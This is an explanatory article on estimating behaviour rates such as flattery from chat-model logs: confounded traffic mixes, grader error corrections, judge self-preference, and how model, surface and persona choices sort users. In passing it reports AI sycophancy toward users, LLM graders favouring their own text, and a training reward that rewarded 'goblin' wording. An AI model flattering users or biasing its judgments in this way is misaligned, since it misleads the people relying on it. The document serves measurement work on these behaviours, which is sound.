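# Off-policy evaluation and matched-traffic comparison of deployed chat models

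## Why conversation logs from two models cannot be compared directly

Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how one system would behave from records that a different system produced. Matched-traffic comparison is simpler and compares two systems only on similar cases. Both help analysts estimate, from logs of ordinary conversations, how often a chat model like ChatGPT or Claude shows some behavior, such as flattering users or lying about having used a tool. Analysts need these methods because the contents of a log depend on who used the model and for what, as well as on how the model behaves.

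Take two models, A and B, that flatter equally often. Each flatters the user in 10% of emotional conversations and in 1% of coding conversations. Emotional talk makes up 60% of A's traffic and only 20% of B's, and the rest is code. An analyst who simply counts flattery in the two logs gets:

- Model A: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%
- Model B: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

A seems to flatter more than twice as often, although nobody could tell the two apart within either kind of conversation. The behavior rate, meaning the share of responses or conversations in which a defined behavior occurs, is a sum over types of context:

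$$R_m = \sum_c p_m(c)\, r_m(c)$$

Here $p_m(c)$ is the share of model *m*'s traffic that falls in context type *c*, and $r_m(c)$ is how often the model shows the behavior in that context. The rate $r_m(c)$ is a property of the model, while $p_m(c)$ depends mostly on the users, the product, the price and the time of year. In the example, differences in $p_m(c)$ account for the whole gap of 3.6 percentage points.

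Differences in traffic can also hide a real difference between the models. Suppose B flatters twice as often as A in each type of conversation, in 20% of emotional conversations and 2% of coding ones. Its raw rate is then 5.6%, still below A's 6.4%, so B looks better overall despite being worse in every type of conversation. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters et al., 2012) illustrates it with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors used it more often for milder cases.

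### How much real traffic differs

Real traffic can differ as much as the invented split of 60% against 20%. *State of AI* (2026) describes traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the text that Anthropic's Claude models processed there, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the text that DeepSeek's models processed. A raw comparison of flattery between those two logs would mostly reflect the difference between programming conversations and casual or roleplay ones.

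Users also choose different models for different tasks within one company's products, though the differences are smaller. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), paying users chose Opus, the company's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The mix of requests also changes over time. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer site between November 2025 and February 2026, so a model measured in November and its successor measured in February would have received different requests. Promotions can change the mix too. *State of AI* links a sudden broadening of xAI's traffic, until then mostly programming, to a free offer in consumer apps. Public logs also differ from one another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat,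 a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and finds that the mix of tasks differs considerably between them and changes over time in both.

These differences in traffic matter because models behave differently depending on what people ask. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier and found flattery (researchers usually say sycophancy) in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. "Personal guidance" is therefore too broad a type, since two models with equal shares of guidance traffic could still differ in raw flattery because one gets more questions about relationships. The types in the formula have to be narrow enough that conversations within a type are interchangeable, and in the limit each type is a single context.

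### Policies, propensities and the response nobody saw

A context is everything the model receives before it answers: the conversation so far, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and any memory, files and tool results. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each context. A chat model is a policy whose action is a written response, and probabilities come in because the same context can yield different text on different runs. If $\pi_m(a \mid x)$ is the probability that model *m* writes response *a* in context *x*, and $b(x,a)$ equals 1 when a grader (a person or a language model that labels responses) finds the behavior and 0 otherwise, the model's factor becomes

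$$r_m(x) = \sum_a \pi_m(a \mid x)\, b(x,a)$$

The logging policy is the one that was running when the data were recorded. The target policy is the one whose behavior the analyst wants to estimate, perhaps without deploying it. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2021) defines off-policy evaluation in the same terms but calls the logging policy the "behavior policy", a common synonym.

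Propensity is the probability that a given context received the model, or the response, that it did. Suppose that each log in the flattery example holds 1,000 conversations. Model A received 600 of the 800 emotional conversations, a propensity of 75%, and 400 of the 1,200 coding conversations, a propensity of one third. Topic is a confounder because it affects both which model answers and how likely flattery is. If a coin flip had decided which model answered, the propensity would have been one half for every conversation, and topic would not have biased the comparison.

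Overlap requires that every action the target policy might take had a real chance of appearing in the log. When the action is the choice of model, each model must sometimes receive each kind of context. If model B never receives questions about spirituality, its log contains no information on how it answers them, and reweighting the other conversations cannot supply it.

A conversation's topic is at least visible in the log. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) concentrates on confounders that nobody records. For example, a user who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries more kindly. How much these hidden traits bias a comparison depends on what is measured. A user's rating can directly reflect the user's taste. A grader's label on the next response is less affected, because a model that keeps no record of its users beyond the context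 can respond only to what the context contains. If two contexts were identical, the user's mood would make no difference to what the model wrote. But contexts in two logs are hardly ever identical, and a topic label leaves out most of what the model read.

What the analyst would like to have is a pair of potential outcomes for every context: whether A's response would flatter, $Y(A)$, and whether B's would, $Y(B)$. The log holds one of the two. The other is counterfactual, a fact about a response that nobody generated. With potential outcomes the raw gap splits exactly in two:

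$$R_A - R_B = \big(E_A[Y(A)] - E_A[Y(B)]\big) + \big(E_A[Y(B)] - E_B[Y(B)]\big)$$

$E_A$ is an average over the contexts that reached A, and $E_B$ is an average over those that reached B. The first bracket compares the two models on the same contexts, and the second compares the two bodies of traffic with the model held fixed. For the identical models, the brackets are 0 and 3.6 points. When B flatters twice as readily as A, it would have flattered 12.8% of A's users. The brackets are then −6.4 and +7.2 points, which nearly cancel and leave a gap of 0.8 points that looks harmless.

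The comparison depends on $E_A[Y(B)]$, how often B would have flattered A's users, which appears in neither log. Analysts can estimate it by matching A's conversations with similar ones that B handled, by replay (giving A's recorded contexts to B), or by importance weighting, which weights each logged response according to how likely the target policy was to produce it.

### Four things a comparison can estimate

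Before choosing a method, the analyst has to decide on the estimand, the exact quantity the comparison is meant to estimate. Four estimands are common in comparisons of chat models.

| Estimand | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The next response on a shared set of contexts | In exactly the same situations, which model shows the behavior more often? |
| A whole conversation held with one model | How often does a person who talks to this model from start to finish meet the behavior? |
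| The model alone | With system prompt, tools and settings held equal, what difference does the model itself make? |
| The deployed system | What do people get from the product as it runs, with its prompt, tools, filters and routing? |

A complete estimand specifies what to count (the next response or the whole conversation), what to compare (the model alone or the deployed system), and the population of contexts. Jin and Syrgkanis distinguish the average outcome if the full target population used a model, $\mu(a) = E[Y(\mathrm{do}(A=a))]$, from the average outcome in one particular context, $q(x,a)$. The "do" means that someone assigns the model instead of letting users choose it. A model with the better $\mu$ can still be the worse choice for a given request.

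Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, distinguish how a model responds to another model's traffic from how it behaves in its own deployment. They take prefixes, which are recorded conversations cut off just after a user message, from model Y's traffic and have model X write the next response. The rate of behavior *c* in those responses is $r_c(X \to Y)$, and the rate when X itself is deployed is $r_c(X)$. The two rates can differ even if the users stay the same, because from the second turn on, the context contains earlier responses from whichever model was deployed. The traffic factor $p_m(c)$ therefore depends partly on the model.

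The guidance conversations suggest how this could happen with flattery. Claude was flattering in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. A model that opens with a blunt assessment may provoke more pushback and then give way to it, and comparing single responses on another model's prefixes would miss that. The prefixes can also affect the response being scored. Anthropic notes that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a prefix full of an older model's flattery makes it harder for a newer model to change course, and the newer model's score then partly reflects the older model's behavior.

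Comparing two models can give a different answer from comparing the systems they are deployed in, and the system prompt is often enough to cause this. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode under two system prompts, one specifying an engaging personality and the other a more distant, professional manner. The assistant's messages contained more emotional cues, such as pet names or personal questions, under the engaging prompt. Operators also edit prompts during a deployment. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more within the deployment of one model than between successive models, and they warn that prompt updates and other adjustments confound that comparison. It is therefore slightly artificial to consider a model alone, because it always answers under some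 prompt and settings, and a difference between two models under one shared prompt may not appear under another.

### From clicks to written responses

Search and advertising companies met the problem years earlier, when they measured clicks rather than flattery. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the engine that places advertisements beside Bing search results, wanted to know whether a strong first advertisement helps or hurts the second. They drew two samples of 2,000 result pages. Users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of pages where the first had a low predicted click rate and on 7.5% where it had a high one. The order reversed once the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's predicted click rate. Where that prediction was low, users clicked the second advertisement on 5.1% of pages with a weak first advertisement and 4.8% of pages with a strong one. Where it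 was high, the rates were 18.1% and 15.6%. The likely confounder was the user's intention, since people who are shopping click more on all advertisements. The researchers noted that another unknown confounder might reverse the result again, and they went on to randomize parts of the engine and reweight the logged data.

An advertising engine picks from a limited stock of ads, so a new engine will often choose one that the old engine also showed. A chat model writes free text, and a response of several hundred words will practically never recur word for word. Two chat models may overlap in theory, because each gives every string of words some tiny probability, but this overlap can still be of little use.

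The other difference helps the analyst, who can easily rerun a model on a stored context. Bottou and colleagues state that replaying old data is valid on the condition that every step between the changed component and the measurement is known. When the measurement is clicks, one of those steps is the user's reaction, which is unknown for a page the user never saw. When the measurement is flattery in the next response, the steps are the context, the model and the grader, and a computer can rerun all of them if the stored context is complete. This advantage disappears when the estimand includes the user's reaction, as a rating or a whole conversation does.

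### Reading a tendency off a log

A claim that a model tends to flatter is a claim about $r_m$, which describes how the model would respond to other people's requests as well as the ones it received. Developers use such claims to decide what to retrain, and outside researchers use them to rank models. Comparing raw logs can give even the wrong direction for a difference. In nearly 400,000 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, Phang and colleagues found most emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. They also ran a 28-day trial in which they randomly assigned 981 participants to text or one of two voices. In the trial, the assistant showed emotional cues more often in text than in either voice. The trial differed from the logged conversations because many participants had set topics and those with voice could also type. Still, the most natural explanation is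 that people who wanted an emotional conversation had been choosing voice.

Adjustment does not always make a difference vanish, and it may settle only part of the question. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, compared three Claude models on conversations that called for judgment rather than facts. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users, by refusing or by promoting opposing values, in 9.5% of them, against 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus also had an unusual workload, with many requests for complete academic papers and for fiction. The researchers then matched two kinds of task, using a sample that was 91% Claude 3.5 Sonnet to represent that model:

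| Measure | 3.5 Sonnet (mostly) | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains the more "values-laden" model after the adjustment. That looks right for strong support in creative writing, but Opus had the lowest matched rate of strong resistance in both tasks. Its overall rate of strong resistance was 9.5%, so it must have resisted more often in the remaining tasks than in fiction or software. The models would need to be compared on those tasks too to tell whether the tasks draw refusals from any model or from Opus in particular.

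## Counting a behavior in conversations and how sure the count is

The rates in the previous section depend on every response being labeled correctly. To estimate such a rate from transcripts, an analyst defines the behavior, chooses the unit to count, draws a sample, has a grader label it, corrects for the grader's mistakes and computes an uncertainty interval. A mistake at any step can create a false difference between two models or hide a real one, even if both received identical traffic.

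### Definition, unit and sample

A small change in how a behavior is defined can change a comparison a lot. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used a strict and a loose set of text patterns to measure how often versions of one model gave the risk warnings expected of someone selling securities. With the strict patterns, the original model gave a warning in 27.6% of the cases that called for one, compared with 6.1% after training for shorter answers. With the loose patterns, the rates were 36.4% and 14.0%. The original model therefore gave warnings 4.5 times as often as the trained version by the strict definition, but 2.6 times as often by the loose one.

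Human readers can disagree about whether a behavior occurred. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) asked outsiders to rate conversations that other people had held with four chatbots. Agreement among the outsiders was only 0.05 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with those of the people who had held the conversations, while GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with them. Raters should agree more about a well-defined behavior, such as claiming to have run a search that never ran, than about politeness or overall quality, which are vaguer. Still, the "true rate" in the formulas below means only the rate that a stated human labeling procedure would find.

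A behavior can be counted per response, per conversation or per user. If each response independently has a 1% chance of containing flattery, a conversation with 10 responses has a 9.6% chance of containing some, and one with 20 responses has an 18.2% chance. A model with longer conversations will therefore have a higher rate per conversation than another model with the same rate per response. The sample also has to fit the unit. A random sample of responses includes more from long conversations and frequent users, so it is suitable for estimating how often responses contain flattery, but not how many users encounter it.

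### How grader errors distort a rate

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity *s* is the share of responses with the behavior that it flags, and its false-positive rate *f* is the share of responses without the behavior that it flags anyway. If the true rate is $\theta$, the grader reports on average

$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate, a true rate of 0.1% appears as 0.59%, and a true rate of 0.2% appears as 0.68%. A model that shows the behavior twice as often as another would therefore have a reported rate only 15% higher. At the lower rate, about 85% of the flagged responses are false positives.

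Errors that differ between models do more harm, because they can make equal rates look different. Suppose both models have a true rate of 0.1%, but the grader sometimes mistakes the second model's warm style for flattery, which raises the false-positive rate for that model to 0.8%. The reported rates are then 0.59% and 0.89%. Collecting more conversations only makes the analyst more confident in this false difference.

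*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem with real graders. They labeled answers to exam questions as right or wrong, so the true rates were known. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but according to the labels from one grader, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. The quantity *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but Gemma was 4.6 points behind according to the same grader's labels.

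An analyst can get some evidence of whether error rates differ between models, without human labels, by checking whether two graders agree equally well on each model. Of the warnings that Han's loose patterns flagged, the strict patterns confirmed 44% on one version of the model and 99% on another. Such a gap is a reason to collect human labels, but it doesn't prove that the error rates differ. The version with 99% also gave warnings far more often, and when a behavior is more common, a larger share of flags are correct. The confirmed share can therefore rise even if both graders' error rates stay the same.

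### Hiding the model's name

Analysts can remove names and other labels and shuffle the order of responses to hide from the grader which model wrote each one, but the style of a response often still identifies its model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that distinguished responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased the text. With only formatting marks such as headings and bullets, accuracy was 73.1%, according to a summary of these results in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026). Accuracy was lower, at 59.8%, for four sizes of a single model family, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

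Current models can identify which company's model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, given a single text, each named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, they were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude.

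Graders tend to favor their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without names. Every model placed its own answer higher than the other graders placed it, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing ranks of the same answer helps separate bias from quality, since a model may rank its own answer first simply because it is the best. Revealing the names shrank the bias by only 0.09 places. The graders were apparently responding to the text, so hiding the names could not have helped much.

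The preference extends to other models in the grader's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) compared four families of open models and found that graders gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other graders gave it. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the grader, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. A plausible explanation is that graders prefer text like their own, although the researchers don't treat the 61% as causal.

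Both experiments asked graders to choose between responses, whereas a behavior count needs a yes or no for each response alone. A grader's bias can differ between comparing responses and judging them one at a time. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places too high in the doctors' test, yet on a five-point scale it scored them 0.75 points lower than other graders did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, provides more direct evidence. After adjusting for each grader's strictness and each model's failure rate, it found that graders were modestly less likely to call a response "Unacceptable" if it came from their own model family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that a grader may favor its own wrong answer because the question is hard, so the fair baseline is how often it favors an equally poor answer from a similar model.

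Length also affects how graders rank answers. Ansari and colleagues found that answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after controlling for which model wrote them. Using graders from several companies reduces the effect of these preferences, but any preference that all the graders share, such as one for long answers, will remain. Measuring the size of the errors for each model requires having people label some of that model's responses.

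### Correcting the rate with human labels

With human labels the analyst can estimate *s* and *f* and solve the error formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for it that includes the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the sample:

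$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of machine-labeled responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labeled responses without and with the behavior. For a rare behavior, the middle term dominates. If *f* is 0.5% but the analyst estimates it as 0.4%, a true rate of 0.1% comes out as 0.21%. Estimating *f* to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 human-labeled responses without the behavior.

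Real label sets are often far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a false-positive rate of 3.2% from three errors in 94 cases, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%. The correction is even less useful when a grader flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in commercial use that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

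The analyst also needs separate error rates for each model. When Fiedler corrected the biology comparison with one set of error rates for both models, the estimated gap went from −12.7 points to −33.0, further from the true gap of +4.8. Separate error rates gave an interval that contained the true gap but was too wide to be useful, from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating *s* and *f*. It takes the machine labels on everything and adds the mean error found on a human-labeled subset:

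$$\hat\theta_{PP} = \hat p + \frac{h - g}{m}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the large sample that the grader flagged. Among the *m* responses that people labeled, *h* is the number in which they found the behavior and *g* is the number that the grader flagged. Suppose the grader flags 590 of 100,000 responses, or 0.59%. People then label another 5,000 responses drawn at random. The grader flagged 30 of these, and people find the behavior in 6. The mean error is (6 − 30)/5,000, or −0.48 percentage points, and adding it to 0.59% gives an estimate of 0.11%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

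For a rare behavior, this correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. With the error rates of the running example, Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of 0.10 points, compared with 0.045 for the 5,000 human labels alone. The error is larger because the grader's many false alarms add noise that the correction has to remove. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found an extreme case with 100 human labels and poorly calibrated grader scores, where the mean squared error was almost 350 times that of the human labels alone. Multiplying the machine labels by a tuning weight $\lambda$ fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable weight guarantees a variance no larger than that of the human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.15, which lowers the standard error only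 from 0.045 to 0.042, about the same reduction as 750 extra human labels would give.

Choosing carefully which responses people read helps more. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes methods that send people the cases where a human label is most informative, then weight each label by one over its chance of selection. In the example, people could read all 590 flagged responses and 4,410 of the others, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.018 points. The usual symmetrical interval is unreliable, though, because the 4,410 will usually contain none of the behavior that the grader missed, and a single case among them would count as about 23.

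All of this depends on the errors being similar in the labeled and unlabeled sets. Labeling a random subset of the same model's responses ensures that, apart from chance differences. Labels from an older model don't, and *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the prediction-powered estimate is then biased unless the mean error happens to be the same for both models. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction, by contrast, still works when the behavior becomes more or less common, provided that *s* and *f* stay the same. But Fiedler's results show that *s* and *f* can differ greatly between two models, so it is safer to collect fresh labels for each model.

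### Denominators that the model changes

A rate can mislead even with perfect labels, if the model influences which cases enter the denominator. Han's study has a clear example. It used 8,139 questions about social groups that the accompanying text gives too little information to answer, so that the correct response is "unknown". Han compared a version of the model before and after safety training:

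| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biased share of the questions answered | 86.23% | 93.04% |
| Biased answers per question asked | 17.16% | 6.70% |

By the first measure safety training made the model more biased, and by the second it removed more than half of the bias. The model had learned to decline. Of its 1,397 biased answers, 827 became "unknown", and it gave only 11 biased answers to questions that it had previously declined. But answers that went against the stereotype fell even faster, from 223 to 40, so biased answers made up a larger share of the few that remained. The two measures are linked by an identity:

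$$\text{biased per question asked} = \text{share answered} \times \text{biased share of answers}$$

The second factor compares different questions before and after, because the questions it includes depend on which ones the model answered. It therefore can't show whether the model's preferences changed on any fixed set of questions. The 6.70% also leaves out 148 responses that Han's program couldn't parse, and including them lowers it slightly, to 6.57%.

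Many denominators in chat logs depend on the model's own behavior. "Lies per tool call" rises if a model stops making the easy calls, and "flattery per conversation with pushback" depends on how often the model provokes pushback. A safer denominator is one that the context fixes before the model responds, such as all requests that a tool could have helped with. Even that is difficult for whole conversations, because the model's earlier responses shape the later contexts. In that case, the analyst can count from the user's first message and report how often the model declined alongside how often it misbehaved.

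### Intervals and sample size

The simplest interval treats responses as independent, but responses to one user tend to resemble each other. If every user contributes *k* responses and two responses to the same user have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the rate is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the log contains about as much information as half that many independent responses. A practical solution is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole users at random with replacement, recomputes the corrected rate, and repeats this several thousand times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole scientific papers in this way and redrew the grader's error rates in every round, so that the interval covered uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the grader's error rates.

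A difference can lose its statistical significance once clustering is taken into account. Han's questions came from 264 templates, and questions from the same template share their wording. One retrained version answered 0.65 points more of the questions than the original, which was statistically significant when Han treated the questions as independent. Resampling whole templates gave an interval from −0.42 to +1.86 points, which includes zero.

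Comparing two models on the same contexts usually works in the opposite direction and narrows the interval. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta_A, \hat\theta_B)$$

and the covariance is positive if the same contexts provoke both models. An ordinary log has only one response per context, so this gain requires replay. The analyst must also keep the pairs together when resampling, as Fiedler recommends.

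How many responses a comparison needs depends mostly on how rare the behavior is. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 observations would distinguish a 65% win rate from 50%. For two rates $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ in separate samples, a 5% two-sided test with 80% power needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{\theta_A(1-\theta_A) + \theta_B(1-\theta_B)}{(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2}$$

responses per model. To tell 20 events per 100,000 responses from 30, *n* is about 390,000. The analyst would expect about 78 events from one model and 117 from the other, and it is these small counts that limit the precision. With the clustering above, the requirement grows to about 760,000.

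Pairing, which compares the two models on the same contexts, could reduce the sample size needed. Suppose that, out of every 100,000 contexts, 15 trigger the behavior in both models, 5 only in the first, and 15 only in the second. Then about 157,000 shared contexts are enough to detect the difference. But if the behavior would not recur when the same model ran again on the same context, the two models will almost never both show it in the same context, and pairing will barely reduce the sample size.

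These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader instead catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of other responses, the measured rates become 518 and 527 per 100,000. Telling them apart then takes about 10 million responses per model, even if the analyst knows the grader's error rates exactly. Checking every flagged response a second time, with people or a stricter grader, takes far less work than collecting that many conversations.

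## Users who choose their model, product or persona, and what matching can correct

Accurate labels do not help if the two models received different conversations, which happens partly because people choose what they talk to. Users pick a model from a menu and reach it through a product surface, such as a phone app, a coding tool or a programming interface. Many also set a persona, meaning a personality setting, custom instruction or character that changes how the model presents itself. Each choice sorts users into different logs and usually changes the model's input as well. Matching and reweighting can correct for the sorting, as far as the log describes it. Whether to remove the changes in input depends on the estimand.

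### The model picker

The users in a model's log can change greatly while the model remains available. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default until August 2025, so its log then included many people who had never opened the model menu. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, but users protested and the company brought it back as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some subscribers had told the company that they needed more time to switch models for uses such as creative ideation, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

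For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) and a second coder read 1,482 posts from the August protest. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6% described both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all writing publicly in English, so these percentages do not describe GPT-4o's users in general. But they show that some people chose the model for reasons closely tied to the behavior an analyst might want to count. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that a version of GPT-4o had already drawn criticism for being almost sycophantic. If its remaining users also wanted more warmth than most, both the model and its users would raise the rate of flattery in its log, and a raw comparison with GPT-5.2 would overstate the difference between the models.

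A test with identical inputs avoids this sorting. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent the same scripted messages, under the same system prompt, to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated grader gave the three models average empathy scores between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10, with no statistically significant difference. The score for recognizing crises rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in safety behavior for lost empathy. That is possible, but the empathy scores were so near the top of the scale that the test could easily have missed a difference in warmth, and the protest was about GPT-5, not the smaller GPT-5-mini.

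Often someone other than the user chooses the model. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that workplaces and universities move to the newest models automatically and can turn on older ones for a limited time. GPT-4o left ChatGPT's ordinary menu on February 13, 2026, but business and education customers kept it until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. For those seven weeks, GPT-4o's ChatGPT log would have come entirely from these customers' Custom GPTs. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that old conversations continued under newer models. A newer model's log therefore includes conversations that GPT-4o partly wrote, which an analyst can exclude by using only conversations that began after the switch.

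### The product surface

People choose a surface mainly for the task, and employers or app developers often choose it for them. The system prompt, tools, usage limits and memory may all change with it, and so may the hardware. In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Claude's responses, and they affected some surfaces far more than others. Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), gives figures for the first, which sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts:

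| Where | Extent of the misrouting |
|---|---|
| All Sonnet 4 requests, from August 5 | about 0.8% |
| All Sonnet 4 requests, at the peak on August 31 | 16% |
| Sonnet 4 on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | less than 0.0004% |
| Claude Code users with at least one misrouted message | about 30% |

If misrouted responses showed some defect 10 percentage points more often than others, the fault at its peak would have added 1.6 points to the overall defect rate and less than 0.02 points to the rate on Bedrock. Matching users' messages across surfaces would not have removed that difference, because the fault was in the servers. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too. The bad responses therefore clustered in certain conversations, and the interval has to allow for that.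 The other two faults did not affect outside platforms.

A second episode came from the product layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, while the programming interface was unaffected:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
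- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16, a new line in the system prompt told the model to write less. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Each of these three changes can mislead an analyst who compares models within Claude Code. Most users left the effort setting at its default, so the company was in effect choosing it for them. After the April reversal, the default was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for every other model, so comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 under default settings also compares two effort levels. The deleted reasoning is harder to spot, because two sessions could look identical in a transcript even though the model had received its earlier reasoning in only one of them. The analyst therefore needs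 a record of what the software sent to the model. The three changes also ran on different schedules, so a comparison has to match on date as well as surface.

### The persona

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a minor verbal habit spread through ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in its responses rose by 175%. When OpenAI later divided responses by the personality that users had selected, one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

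$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

A raw comparison of two models could therefore reverse because slightly more of one model's users had picked Nerdy. If the other personalities kept their rates, removing Nerdy would cut goblin mentions per response by about 66% without changing the model's weights. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026 and attributes a fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking's goblin mentions to that.

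The split by personality does not explain why Nerdy responses mentioned goblins so often. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, but people who pick that personality may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI had better evidence from training, where it could compare responses to the same problem. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above those without. The topic can't explain that preference, because the problem was the same for the responses being compared.

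The habit had also spread beyond the persona. During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did in conversations without Nerdy. An analyst who compares only default-personality conversations would still find this difference, and should find it, because the habit was by then part of the model's default behavior.

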